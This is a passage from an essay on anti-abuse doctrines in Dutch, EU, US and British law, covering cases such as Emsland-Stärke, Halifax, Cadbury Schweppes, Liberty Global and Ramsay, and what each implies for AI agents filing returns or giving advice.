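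An agent could therefore have gone through article 10a condition by condition, reached the right answer on each, and still filed an incorrect return.

Courts can also apply fraus legis to only part of a loan. According to KPMG Meijburg's *Hoge Raad bevestigt fraus legis ten aanzien van renteaftrek bij overnameholding* (2025), the Hoge Raad did this in the "Coffee" case of 19 December 2025. It applied the doctrine to the part of the loan that had paid for a takeover, but found no abuse in the part that had replaced an existing debt of the company taken over.

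### Two cases where tax was the motive and the doctrine did not apply

In a judgment of 22 March 2024, the Hoge Raad applied the doctrine to one lender and refused to apply it to others in the same deal. A private equity group had bought Dutch companies through a Dutch holding company, which borrowed from several companies in Guernsey. "Fund V" was behind one of the loans. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, investors in another of the group's funds had made their loan through this separate fund, which held nothing else. The court held that the investors had artificially avoided being affiliated with the borrower. It treated the affiliation condition in article 10a as met and restricted the deduction, much as article 6(4) of the Spanish code would have required.

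The other lenders were not affiliated with the borrower, and nobody had disguised an affiliation. The tax authority argued that deducting the interest on their loans conflicted with the purpose of the Act as a whole. The Hoge Raad disagreed. According to KPMG Meijburg (2024), it reasoned that the abuse to be prevented was draining profits within a group, and the company had not done that, although it had saved tax. This reasoning applied even if the company did not need the loans for its business aims and would not have taken them without the tax motive. According to the tax journal NL Fiscaal, the court's adviser, Advocate General Wattel, had reached a different conclusion.

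It is hard to see why this company should keep its deduction when the company in the Spectacles case lost it. In both cases, the money came from investors whose stakes were too small to make them affiliates. The main difference seems to be that in the Spectacles case the money passed through a parent company that owned the borrower. An agent that understood the doctrine well in general terms could easily have predicted one of these results wrongly.

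An older case, which reached the Hoge Raad in 1987, is a clearer example of a refusal to apply fraus legis. Parliament had made a rule against selling life insurance policies to buyers abroad, who could collect the proceeds beyond the reach of Dutch tax. It deliberately left out sales to buyers in the Netherlands because they would in principle pay tax on the proceeds themselves. The buyer in this case was Dutch but had losses to set against the proceeds. Avoiding tax was the parties' only motive, but the court refused to apply fraus legis because parliament had considered sales to Dutch taxpayers and chosen to exempt them. To predict that outcome, an agent would have had to read what parliament said when it made the exception, because the parties' motive suggested the opposite.

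## When does EU law call the use of a right abusive?

Under EU law, the use of a right is abusive when someone meets a rule's formal conditions without achieving its purpose, and has created those conditions artificially to get the advantage the rule offers. Courts look for a conflict with the rule's purpose and for a motive, much as Dutch courts do under fraus legis. But the EU principle also covers farm subsidies, consumer contracts and data protection, and it applies in countries whose parliaments never enacted it.

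### Starch that went to Switzerland and came straight back

The test comes from the European Court of Justice's *Emsland-Stärke GmbH v. Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2000). The court, the EU's highest, answers national courts' questions about EU law and usually leaves those courts to apply the answers to the facts. In the 1980s the European Community, the EU's forerunner, paid refunds to exporters of farm products so that they could compete on the world market, where prices were lower. To get the kind of refund in this case, an exporter normally had to prove only that the goods had left the Community unaltered within 60 days.

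Between April and June 1987 Emsland-Stärke, a German company, sent several consignments of a potato starch product to Switzerland. The declared recipients were two companies at the same address in Lucerne, run by the same people. German customs paid Emsland-Stärke an export refund. Investigators later found that the starch had cleared Swiss customs and gone straight back to Germany, unaltered and by the same means of transport. Some wheat starch went through Switzerland to Italy in a similar way. The round trips were profitable because the refund was high and the duty on bringing starch back in was particularly low. Customs demanded about 320,000 German marks back.

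Emsland-Stärke replied that it had not known what its buyers meant to do with the starch. It also had a good argument from the text. The court agreed that it had met all the formal conditions, and the regulation let the authorities ask for proof that goods had really gone onto the foreign market, but only before they paid the refund. Customs had missed the chance to use this safeguard.

The court held that the company could still lose the refund if the German court established two things:

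- **Objective element:** despite formal observance of the conditions, the purpose of the rules has not been achieved.
- **Subjective element:** the person intended to obtain an advantage from the rules by artificially creating the conditions for it.

The German court thought that the round trips had defeated the purpose of the refund, but it still needed evidence of intention, such as collusion between the exporter and the Swiss importer. Emsland-Stärke pointed out that one Swiss company had sold some of the starch to the other before it left Switzerland, which looked like ordinary trade. The European Court of Justice thought that a sale between such closely connected companies could itself be a sign that the operation was artificial.

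An exporter whose customer unexpectedly sent the goods back would keep its refund under this test, because it would not have intended to create the conditions for the refund artificially. The two exporters' customs papers could be identical, so an AI agent that prepares refund claims would need to know what its principal had arranged with the buyer to tell the cases apart.

The court held that an exporter that abusively claims an export refund has received money it was not owed. It must repay that money even though claiming a refund is optional and repayment is not a penalty. An agent that submits such a claim is therefore asking for money that its principal has no right to keep.

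### A bank that could recover less than 5% of its VAT

The European Court of Justice adapted the test to tax in *Halifax and Others* (2006), a case about value added tax (VAT). A business can recover the VAT it pays to its suppliers if it charges VAT to its customers, but generally not if its services are exempt from VAT. Halifax, a British bank, could recover less than 5% of the VAT it paid because most of its services were exempt.

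Halifax needed to build call centres on four sites. If it had simply hired builders, it would have had to bear nearly all the VAT on their work. Instead it used three companies that it owned, Leeds Development, County and Property. For the first three sites, the plan went as follows:

1. On 29 February 2000 Halifax agreed to lend Leeds Development up to £59 million. It also paid Leeds Development a little over £120,000 for some construction work, which gave that company a taxable sale.
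2. On the same day Leeds Development paid County £44.8 million in advance for building the call centres, including more than £6.6 million in VAT. Its accounting period ended that day, and it claimed almost £6.7 million back from the tax authority.
3. County hired independent builders to do the work. The builders also gave warranties directly to Halifax.
4. On 6 April Halifax granted leases of the sites to Leeds Development, which agreed to pass them on to Property, which agreed to sublet the buildings to Halifax. These dealings were exempt from VAT and would have reduced what Leeds Development could recover, but by then its new tax year had begun.

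The fourth site followed the same pattern and added a claim of about £455,000, which brought the total to more than £7 million. The companies argued that the arrangements were genuine because builders really put up the call centres and the subsidiaries expected to make small profits.

Suppose for simplicity that the builders charged £7 million in VAT, that County charged Leeds Development the same amount, and that the VAT on the £120,000 of work can be ignored. The scheme would then have changed the group's position like this:

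| | Halifax hires the builders | With the scheme | After the court's redefinition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halifax recovers | under £350,000 | nothing | under £350,000 |
| Leeds Development recovers | nothing | £7 million | nothing |
| County pays to the tax authority | nothing | £7 million | nothing |
| County recovers | nothing | £7 million | nothing |
| The group recovers, overall | under £350,000 | £7 million | under £350,000 |

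The British tax authority first argued that a transaction made only to avoid VAT is not a "supply", so the scheme fell outside the wording of the VAT directive (an EU law that member states must put into effect through their own legislation). The court rejected this, holding that "supply" and "economic activity" are objective terms and that a trader's motive is irrelevant to whether a transaction meets them. The answer would be different for false tax returns and improper invoices, because those are evasion. Unlike *Gregory*, *Halifax* therefore leaves little doubt that the taxpayer had satisfied the directive's wording.

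The companies did less well against the authority's second argument, which was abuse. The court held that abuse in VAT requires a tax advantage that would be contrary to the purpose of the provisions, and objective factors showing that the "essential aim" of the transactions was to obtain that advantage. It concluded from the structure of the directive and its own earlier judgments that VAT recovery exists to relieve traders of the tax on their taxable activities. A bank that could recover only a small part of its VAT in the normal course of business would defeat that purpose if it recovered all of it by routing the work through subsidiaries.

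A national court may consider how artificial the transactions are and how the parties are connected when it decides what the essential aim was. Here the British tribunal had already concluded from the directors' evidence that the only purpose was to avoid VAT. The European Court of Justice added two limits that resemble what Judge Hand had written in the 1930s. Taxpayers may structure their business to limit their tax, and the prohibition of abuse is not relevant if the activity may have some explanation other than a tax advantage.

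When a national court finds abuse, it recharacterises the transactions, or "redefines" them in the EU court's term. The British tax authority argued that the independent builders had supplied Halifax directly, because Halifax had provided the money, occupied the sites throughout and held the warranties. On that view, Halifax could recover its usual small share of the VAT.

Redefinition also works in the taxpayer's favour. If the authority cancels Leeds Development's refund, it must give credit for the VAT that County owed only because of the scheme. So an agent asked to correct these returns would have to recalculate the tax of every company involved as though Halifax had hired the builders itself, rather than just delete the refund claim.

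### Moving to Dublin for the tax rate

Cadbury Schweppes, the British confectionery group, had two finance companies in Dublin that raised money and lent it to the rest of the group. They paid tax at 10%, and nobody disputed that the group had chosen Dublin solely for that reason. Under Britain's controlled foreign company rules, a parent could owe British tax on a foreign subsidiary's profits if the subsidiary paid less than three quarters of the tax it would have paid in Britain. The British tax authority demanded £8.6 million for 1996.

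In *Cadbury Schweppes and Cadbury Schweppes Overseas* (2006), the group relied on freedom of establishment, the right of people and companies in one member state to set up in another. The European Court of Justice held that using this freedom to pay less tax is not in itself an abuse. The court considered the purpose of the freedom, which is to let people and companies take part in another country's economic life on a stable and continuing basis. A subsidiary that is really established in Dublin and does genuine business there serves that purpose, even if it is there only for tax reasons.

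Britain could therefore tax the parent only for "wholly artificial arrangements" meant to escape the tax normally due. The court wanted evidence that outsiders can check, particularly of the subsidiary's premises, staff and equipment, and said the company must have a chance to provide it. A subsidiary that is only a letterbox would fail this test. It does not matter that the group could have done the same work just as well in Britain.

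The British legislation had a motive test, which exempted a company that could show that saving tax was not one of its main purposes. The court said that the legislation would still be contrary to EU law if this test meant that Britain would tax a parent because of its motive, without objective evidence of an artificial arrangement.

The test in *Cadbury Schweppes* is narrower than in *Halifax*, probably because the disputes differed. The *Halifax* companies were claiming an advantage that the VAT rules themselves offered, whereas in *Cadbury Schweppes* a government wanted to restrict a freedom guaranteed by treaty and justified this as preventing abuse. A broad definition of abuse would have let governments take back much of that freedom.

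An agent could therefore advise a company to move its finance department to Dublin, with an office and a dozen employees, purely to pay less tax. The statutory purpose the court found supports the move, so only the wider spirit of the law could justify a refusal. The foreign subsidiary in the opening example is different, because all it did was hold some securities for a few days. If it had no staff or premises, it would look very much like a letterbox company.

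*X BV* (C-585/22, October 2024), the Dutch dispute about a loan from a Belgian finance company, shows that an arrangement can be wholly artificial even if it involves no letterbox company. The Hoge Raad had asked whether EU law allowed the Netherlands to refuse the interest deduction even though the interest was at a market rate. An earlier judgment, *Lexel* (2021), had seemed to protect loans on market terms. In *X BV* the court held that market terms are not enough if the loan itself has no economic justification, and that the state may then refuse the whole deduction. An agent can compare an interest rate with the market fairly easily, but it will find it harder to judge whether the company had any reason to borrow from that lender in the first place.

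### A principle that needs no statute

Member states normally have to pass legislation to give effect to a directive, and a state that has failed to do so cannot rely on the directive against its own citizens. In *Cussens*, three Irish property owners argued that the prohibition of abuse likewise could not be applied to them, because Ireland had never enacted one.

*The prohibition of abusive practices in the sphere of VAT is applicable* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, gives the facts of the case. Mr Cussens, Mr Jennings and Mr Kingston had built 15 holiday homes to sell. On 8 March 2002 they leased the homes to a connected company for 20 years and one month, and the company leased them back to the owners for two years. The parties cancelled both leases on 3 April, and the owners sold the homes in May. Irish law charged VAT on the long lease,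 as the first supply of the properties, and so charged none on the sales. The Irish tax authority ignored the leases and demanded VAT on the sales.

Ireland had no statute implementing the *Halifax* principle, and the court held that it did not need one. The prohibition of abuse comes from a long line of judgments in various areas of EU law, not from the VAT directive, and it applies to advantages under treaties, regulations and directives. It is therefore a general principle of EU law, and an authority may rely on it to refuse a VAT exemption even if national law has no such rule. The court applied it to leases from 2002, four years before *Halifax*, and rejected the objection that this violated legal certainty.

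*Prohibition of abusive practices as a “general principle” of EU law*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, credits *Cussens* with introducing this principle and notes that the court has since confirmed it. The court did so in *Ömer Altun* (2018), which concerned social security certificates for workers posted abroad, and in a group of Danish tax cases decided on 26 February 2019. In that group, *N Luxembourg 1* (C-115/16 and joined cases) dealt with interest, while *T Danmark* and *Y Denmark* (C-116/16 and C-117/16) dealt with dividends.

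EU directives exempt many such payments from tax in the paying company's country if they go to an associated company in another member state. In the Danish cases, Danish companies had paid companies elsewhere in the EU, and the tax authority believed the money was really meant for investors or parent companies outside the EU. If the Danish companies had paid those owners directly, the directives would not have applied. Denmark had no specific legislation against this kind of abuse at the time.

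The court went further than in *Cussens*, holding that national authorities and courts must refuse the exemption in cases of abuse, whether or not national law provides for refusal. It added that a company may be a mere conduit if it passes on all or almost all of the money soon after receiving it and has no real business of its own.

An agent would have got the law wrong if it had claimed the exemption because it found no anti-abuse rule in the Danish statutes of the time. This is about the best evidence in any of these legal systems that the law includes doctrines as well as the words of statutes. But the EU doctrine covers only advantages that EU law provides, so where a purely national rule is at stake, the agent has to look for a national doctrine or statute.

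### Article 6 and the question of how much tax motive is too much

For company taxation, member states now also have a written rule in Article 6 of the Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive (2016/1164). It is a general anti-avoidance rule, meaning one that covers abusive arrangements across a whole tax. When calculating corporate tax, a member state "shall ignore" an arrangement or series of arrangements on two conditions. The taxpayer must have put it in place for "the main purpose or one of the main purposes" of obtaining a tax advantage that "defeats the object or purpose of the applicable tax law". The arrangement must also be "not genuine having regard to all relevant facts and circumstances". Arrangements are non-genuine to the extent that they lack "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality".

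Unlike section 7701(o) of the American code, article 6 explicitly mentions the law's purpose, so even an agent that followed only the article's text would have to consider that purpose.

As worded, article 6 requires a weaker tax motive than *Halifax* did. Under *Halifax*, the essential aim had to be a tax advantage, and the court explained in *Part Service* (2008) that this meant the principal aim, not necessarily the only one. Under article 6, it is enough that a tax advantage is one of the main purposes. Suppose a company sets up a holding company both to save tax and to prepare for a joint venture, and cares equally about both. Saving tax is probably not its essential aim, but it is one of its main purposes.

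The difference matters less than it seems. If the joint venture is real, the holding company has a valid commercial reason, and article 6 does not apply to that extent. Some condition of this kind was probably unavoidable, because the British motive test in *Cadbury Schweppes* also used the phrase "one of the main purposes", and the court did not accept that such a motive was sufficient by itself. The case law has also moved towards the directive's wording. In the Danish cases, the court described an artificial arrangement as one in which a tax advantage is the principal objective or one of the principal objectives.

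KPMG Meijburg's *CJEU rules on abuse and participation exemption* (2025) reports that the court used the same threshold in *Nordcurrent* (C-228/24). The case concerned a similar anti-abuse rule in the Parent-Subsidiary Directive, which covers dividends within groups of companies. According to the law firm Harneys' *A new CJEU’s landmark decision on the parent-subsidiary directive* (2025), Nordcurrent, a Lithuanian video game developer, set up a British subsidiary in 2009 to distribute its games. It later moved the subsidiary's functions to Lithuania, and the subsidiary stopped operating in 2019. When the Lithuanian tax authority audited 2018 and 2019, it called the subsidiary a non-genuine arrangement and wanted to tax the dividends Nordcurrent had received from it.

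On 3 April 2025, the CJEU ruled that the anti-abuse rule in the Parent-Subsidiary Directive is not limited to conduit companies. Loyens & Loeff's *CJEU rules on the application of the GAAR under the PSD* notes that this was the court's first judgment on using the rule to deny a parent company's exemption for dividends it receives. The Danish cases had been about tax in the country the dividends came from. NOB's *CFE Opinion Statement on the anti-abuse provision in the Parent Subsidiary Directive* stresses that an authority still has to prove both a non-genuine arrangement and an intention to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the directive's purpose. The authority also cannot look only at the situation when the subsidiary pays the dividend. A company that is winding down may have few staff left by then, even if it earned the money through years of real business.

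The tax advantage must also be assessed broadly. According to the abstract of *Nordcurrent group* (2025), an article in *European Taxation*, the test is the overall tax burden of the investment, not the dividend exemption in isolation. Britain taxed company profits at 19% in 2018 and 2019, while Lithuania's standard rate was 15%. An agent that saw only untaxed dividends arriving in Lithuania might suspect abuse, even though the group could well have paid more tax by earning the profits in Britain than in Lithuania.

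The tax scholar de la Feria sees no obvious obstacle to having both a written anti-abuse rule and an unwritten principle if courts apply the more specific one before the more general. An agent could follow the same order, provided that it goes on to the general principle when the specific rule does not cover the arrangement.

### Scaffolding and newsletters

Two judgments from March 2026 applied the principle to rights unrelated to tax. In *Eisenberger Gerüstbau*, decided on 5 March, a German homeowner hired a scaffolding company under a contract drafted by her architect. According to *Reconsideration or entrapment?* (2026), a commentary on the case, the scaffolding stood for almost a year while she paid nearly €100,000 in bills. When the work that needed the scaffolding was finished, she withdrew from the contract and demanded all her money back.

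Consumers who make a contract at a distance, for example by email, normally have 14 days to withdraw. They have another 12 months if the trader fails to tell them about this right, as the scaffolding company had failed to do. The court doubted whether this was a distance contract, because her side had drafted it and the company had only signed it, but left that question to the German court. It also explained when withdrawal would be abusive if she did have the right.

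According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026), withdrawing near the end of the extended period is not enough to show abuse. The extension partly serves to penalise traders who fail to inform their customers, so a consumer who benefits from it is using it as intended. But this contract came entirely from the consumer's side, which suggested that her withdrawal might not serve to protect consumers. The German court would also have to find the subjective element, and could consider evidence that she had timed the withdrawal solely to get the full benefit of the scaffolding without paying for it.

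According to the commentary, a consumer who profits from a trader's mistake is not abusing the right, because abuse requires someone to have created the situation in advance, or at least to have been explicitly aware of doing so. On this reading, a consumer's agent that noticed a missing notice could tell her about the extra 12 months. It would risk a finding of abuse if it had planned the contract and the withdrawal together from the start.

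The other case, *Brillen Rottler*, concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. A man in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and thirteen days later asked for access to his data. The company refused, saying he routinely subscribed to newsletters, sent such requests and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 for the refusal.

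The regulation allows a company to refuse "excessive" requests and gives repetition as an example. *A request for access to one’s own personal data* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises the judgment of 19 March. The court held that even a first request can be excessive if the company shows that the person made it to artificially create the conditions for compensation, and not to learn how the company was using the data or check that the use was lawful. The man's record of similar requests and claims may count as evidence, as may the facts that he gave his data voluntarily and asked for access soon afterwards.

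The court kept this exception narrow, and the company has to prove the abusive intention. People often want their data for reasons unrelated to data protection, such as preparing a lawsuit, and *Can the right of access be abused?*, published by MediaLaws, points out that such a purpose is not enough to justify a refusal. The court also confirmed that a company may owe compensation for wrongly refusing access. But claimants must show actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause. The German court still had to rule on the man's requests.

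The two elements from the starch case thus apply outside tax too, but here it is less clear that someone who loses an advantage because of abuse has also broken the law. Suppose a user tells an agent to subscribe to 500 newsletters and send each company an access request, hoping that some will refuse. The companies could refuse such requests, but the GDPR does not forbid the user from sending them. The agent has a stronger legal reason to stop when the user asks it to claim compensation, because it would then be demanding payment for a loss the user deliberately caused.

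## Do these doctrines interpret a statute or override it?

Courts have given both answers. On the interpretive view, a judge uses an anti-abuse doctrine to work out what a provision means. On the override view, the judge accepts that the taxpayer satisfied the provision but applies a separate rule that takes the benefit away. Hand presented his decision in *Gregory* as interpretation, while the appeal court in *Coltec* disallowed a loss that it agreed fell within the words of the statute.

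If the doctrine interprets the tax code, an agent that claimed the $10 million deduction from the circle of securities in the opening example misread the word "loss". If the doctrine overrides the code, the agent read "loss" correctly but missed another rule of law. The company owes the $2.1 million either way, so the argument about AI agents holds under both views.

The answer affects how far the agent's duty extends. If the doctrines interpret the statute, they can deny a tax benefit only where some word in the provision can bear a narrower meaning. If they override it, no such word is needed, but someone with authority must have made the overriding rule, and it applies only when its own conditions, such as a tax motive, are met. An agent that took the override view would still have to check whether such a rule applied after finding that a provision covered its principal's case.

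Judges on the Tenth Circuit, the US federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states, argued openly about whether these doctrines interpret a statute or override it in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026).

### Project Soy

In 2018 Liberty Global, Inc., an American telecommunications company with a British parent, held 56.6% of a listed Belgian holding company through a foreign subsidiary. The holding company owned the telecoms business Telenet Group. Liberty Global planned for the subsidiary to sell its stake in the holding company to the British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion, and wanted to avoid American tax on the gain.

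Congress rewrote the taxation of foreign profits at the end of 2017. Under the new rules, an American company generally pays tax every year on the earnings of foreign companies it controls. Section 245A lets it deduct dividends from foreign companies. According to the trial court, Congress intended this deduction only for earnings exempt from the yearly tax. When a foreign company is sold, the seller's gain counts as a dividend up to the amount of the company's accumulated earnings.

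These rules left a gap because the yearly tax applied only if the foreign company still had an American shareholder on the last day of its tax year. If Liberty Global sold before that day, the year's earnings would escape the yearly tax but still turn the gain into a deductible dividend. The plan required large earnings, so Liberty Global and its advisers designed a way to create them, which they called Project Soy. The companies carried it out over four days in December 2018.

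1. Telenet Group used a procedure in Belgian company law to reduce the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which left it owing money to the holding company.
2. The holding company bought a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. For American tax purposes, the financing company's loans to Telenet Group now counted as the holding company's own.
3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares, and changed its legal form. American tax law had treated it as part of the holding company and now had to treat it as a separate corporation. On paper, the holding company had exchanged its business for shares and debt in a new company, at a gain of billions.
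4. On 28 December Liberty Global's subsidiary sold its stake in the holding company to the British parent for a $3.2 billion promissory note.

The first three steps produced $4.8 billion of earnings, although the Belgian companies had dealt only with one another. Liberty Global's 56.6% share was about $2.7 billion, which exceeded its $2.4 billion gain. Liberty Global could therefore treat the whole gain as a dividend and deduct it.

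In 2019 the Treasury closed the gap with a backdated regulation, as Liberty Global's advisers had warned it might. The company followed the regulation in its first tax return and reported almost $2 billion of the new earnings as taxable. Two months later it filed an amended return that treated the regulation as invalid and claimed the full deduction. It then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The trial court agreed that the regulation was invalid, because the Treasury had issued it without first letting the public comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine.

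Few cases test the question so directly. On appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy complied mechanically with the tax code. Liberty Global had admitted that none of the first three steps meaningfully changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose, so those steps met neither condition in section 7701(o). It argued on appeal that the doctrine was irrelevant because Project Soy complied with the code and the doctrine cannot "override tax statutes", but it did not claim that Congress had meant the deduction to work as Project Soy used it.

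### The majority's answer

On 21 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit ruled against Liberty Global by two votes to one. Judge Murphy, writing for the majority, rejected the company's claim that the doctrine is "a mere interpretive tool" that cannot override the code's literal terms. He cited many appeal decisions, including *Coltec*, in which courts had disregarded transactions that met those terms, and he read *Gregory* as doing the same. In his view, Congress adopted this power along with the doctrine because section 7701(o) takes the doctrine from earlier judgments. He added in a footnote that Congress acted partly because the trial court in *Coltec* had denied that judges had this power.

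This is about as explicit as an endorsement of the override view could be, but Murphy did not claim that judges may override Congress. He held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress", and he accepted that Congress can explicitly grant a benefit even to economically meaningless transactions. The court thus set aside the literal reading of one provision to serve Congress's purpose, and it did so under another provision that Congress had enacted. The dates also support the majority, because Congress passed section 7701(o) in 2010 and section 245A in 2017, so anyone who read section 245A in 2018 could find the doctrine in the same code. An agent could therefore take the doctrine into account without a theory of judicial power.

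Liberty Global also argued that Project Soy consisted partly of ordinary choices of the kind the House Budget Committee had not wanted to disturb, such as setting up a corporation and financing it with debt. Murphy answered that the transaction to examine was the whole project. The company had admitted that it probably would not have taken the first three steps unless it was planning the sale. He wrote that if ordinary steps could protect a scheme, advisers would quickly learn to include some in every scheme.

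The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) warns that this creates a risk for any tax planning that relies on the literal operation of detailed provisions. It also notes that the court gave no test for when the doctrine is relevant, and another firm, Davis Polk, finds no meaningful guidance in the decision. The criticism is partly fair. Murphy identified one kind of case in which the doctrine is relevant, but an agent planning an ordinary restructuring would also want to know when it is not. The agent can still learn from the judgment that it must examine a plan as a whole, since an agent that checked Project Soy one step at a time would have found little to object to.

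### Judge Eid's dissent

Judge Eid would have let Liberty Global's claim go forward. She began by arguing that relevance is a separate threshold. Section 7701(o) covers only transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and Congress would have had no reason to say so if relevance meant only failing the two conditions. The trial judge had denied that there was any separate step. Murphy called the issue "a red herring" because the trial judge had found anyway that Project Soy defeated Congress's purpose. Eid thought this gave the government "a blank check to declare any transactions it does not like" to be abusive.

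The section leaves courts to decide from older case law whether the doctrine is relevant, but Eid acknowledges that no court before 2010 had used the word "relevant" in this way. She concluded from the pattern in the older cases that the doctrine is relevant only if the provision granting the benefit uses a term that depends on economic reality or on the taxpayer's motive. In *Gregory* the term was "reorganization". In *Knetsch v. United States* (1960) it was "indebtedness", and the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who claimed interest deductions really owed a debt. In *Coltec* the term was "loss". On her account, the doctrine helps courts interpret such terms and is not "a free-floating override".

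Where the provision has no such term, Eid would let the taxpayer's result stand. She relied heavily on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which a savings institution swapped mortgages that had fallen in value for very similar ones to report its losses for tax purposes. The Supreme Court allowed the deduction, although the swap had hardly changed the institution's economic position. The losses were real, and the institution had only chosen when to report them.

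Eid thought Liberty Global had done much the same. Its gain came from a real telecoms business, and the government objected to the date of the sale. If the subsidiary had sold after December, the government would have taxed the earnings from the third step, so it could hardly call them artificial because the sale took place on December 28. She thought Congress had left a gap that judges should not fill.

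Her best point is the one about dates, but Project Soy looks like a closer case on her own test than she allows. She accepts that a court can use the doctrine to ask whether the project really generated "earnings", and Liberty Global had admitted that the steps that created those earnings left its economic position essentially unchanged. A judge could accept her whole account of relevance and still conclude that there were no earnings of the kind section 245A requires.

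Her approach also does not support letter-only compliance in general. She counts "loss" among the words that depend on economic reality, so the circle of securities would fail under her test as it would under Murphy's. An agent that followed her view would refuse to claim the circular loss but might well carry out Project Soy.

Both judges cite *Santander Holdings* (2016), in which another appeals court suggested that the doctrine is perhaps best seen as a tool of statutory interpretation. Eid quotes that remark, and Murphy lists the case among those in which courts disregarded transactions that met the code's literal terms. The *Santander* court evidently thought that disregarding such a transaction was compatible with interpreting the statute.

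### Patel and the threshold question

The U.S. Tax Court, which hears federal tax disputes, had already addressed the relevance threshold in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). The case concerned "microcaptive" insurance, in which a business's owners set up a small insurance company to cover it. The business deducts the premiums, and the insurer, if it is small enough, can choose to pay no tax on them. If the insurance is not genuine, the owners have only moved money to where it won't be taxed.

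The Tax Court held that relevance is a separate question from the two conditions. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* quotes the court as saying that "Congress could not have been clearer" about this. To decide relevance, the court examined how earlier judges had applied the doctrine to the provision at issue. It found the doctrine relevant, and the IRS won, so treating relevance as a separate question doesn't necessarily help the taxpayer. Olivo (2026), in *Tax Court Can't Override Insurance Regulators, 5th Circ. Told*, reports that an eye doctor and his wife, evidently the Patels, have asked the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals to reverse the ruling, arguing that the Tax Court overstepped state insurance regulators.

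The threshold may now depend on where a taxpayer is located. According to Mondaq, the Tax Court generally follows the precedents of the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal. Two companies could carry out identical transactions and face different tests in the Tax Court, so an agent applying the tax code also needs to know where its principal is located.

Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear its case in June 2026. In its petition, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal* (2026), the company described the doctrine as "a canon of statutory interpretation" that the ruling would transform into something else. Several business groups supported the petition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the relevance clause "an important guardrail" and argued that the majority had bypassed it. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation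 (2026) told the court that its ruling was inconsistent with other courts' decisions. The American Forest & Paper Association counted four competing standards for relevance, from the trial judge, the majority, Judge Eid and the Tax Court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global, Urging Tenth Circuit to Rein in* (2026).

These critics are in effect complaining that the court has turned the economic substance doctrine into a general anti-avoidance rule. The comparison is apt, because under Murphy's approach a company loses a benefit that Congress did not intend if the transaction had no real economic effect or no substantial non-tax purpose. This is close to article 6 of the EU directive, and stricter in one respect, because a transaction whose only purpose is to reduce tax fails even if it has a real economic effect. It is less clear that the resemblance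 is an objection, since section 7701(o) is a statute and does not confine the doctrine to provisions that contain words like "loss".

The Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 17 August 2026. Judges Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid dissented, and Eid wrote that the majority's test leaves too much to courts and the government. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026), Liberty Global disclosed on 3 November that it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The government is separately suing to collect about $284 million in tax and penalties that it says the company owes for 2018. Unless the Supreme Court reverses the decision, an agent advising a company in Denver must follow the majority's rule, even if it agrees with the dissent.

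### The British answer

British courts say their doctrine is only interpretation, though they took more than twenty years to settle on this view. The doctrine takes its name from *W.T. Ramsay Ltd v Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). Ramsay, a farming company with a taxable gain, bought a ready-made scheme designed to produce a new, tax-exempt gain and a matching deductible loss. Apart from the scheme's costs, the company would end up where it had started.

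The House of Lords, then the highest court, declined to examine each step in isolation. Lord Wilberforce reasoned that if one stage of a planned operation creates a loss and a later stage cancels it, the result is not the kind of loss the legislation deals with. The circle of securities would very likely fail for the same reason.

Three years later, the Lords seemed to go further. In *Furniss v Dawson* (1984), a family wanted to sell shares in its companies and postpone the tax. It exchanged them for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which then sold the original shares to the buyer. The Lords taxed the family as though it had sold to the buyer directly. Lord Brightman said courts could disregard a step inserted into a prearranged series if the step had no commercial purpose apart from avoiding tax. Many lawyers took this for a judge-made rule that applied regardless of the statute's wording.

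The Lords rejected that reading in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson* (2004). A leasing company in the Barclays group had bought a gas pipeline from Ireland's state gas company for about £91 million and leased it back. It claimed the statutory tax allowances for spending on equipment. The tax authority objected that the money had gone round in a circle. The Irish company had to leave most of the price on deposit as security for its rent, and that money had returned to Barclays through a chain of deposits.

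Barclays won. The Lords adopted a formula from Ribeiro, a Hong Kong judge, under which courts must read the statute in light of its purpose and decide whether it was meant to apply to the transaction "viewed realistically". Parliament had granted these allowances to lessors who really spent money on equipment for their leasing business, and Barclays had done so, whatever the seller then did with the money. The Lords added that courts should read every statute this way and that tax law has no special doctrine of its own.

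An agent that had learned to treat circular payments as a sign of abuse would have wrongly told Barclays not to claim the allowances. The payments in *Ramsay* were also circular, but the statute there required a loss, and the circularity showed that nobody had lost anything.

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, applied the same method in *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale Borough Council* (2021). By statute, whoever is "entitled to possession" of an empty commercial building in England must pay a local tax called business rates. Some owners leased their buildings to newly formed companies that had no assets or business, and that then went into liquidation or were dissolved. The leases were legally valid, so on the ordinary meaning of the words the companies owed the tax, even though they could never pay it.

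The court held that, on the facts the councils alleged, the owners had remained liable. Parliament taxes empty buildings partly to encourage whoever controls them to bring them back into use. The words "entitled to possession" therefore did not cover a company with no real or practical ability to decide whether anyone occupied the building. The court read the phrase more narrowly than property lawyers usually would, and did not need another rule to displace it.

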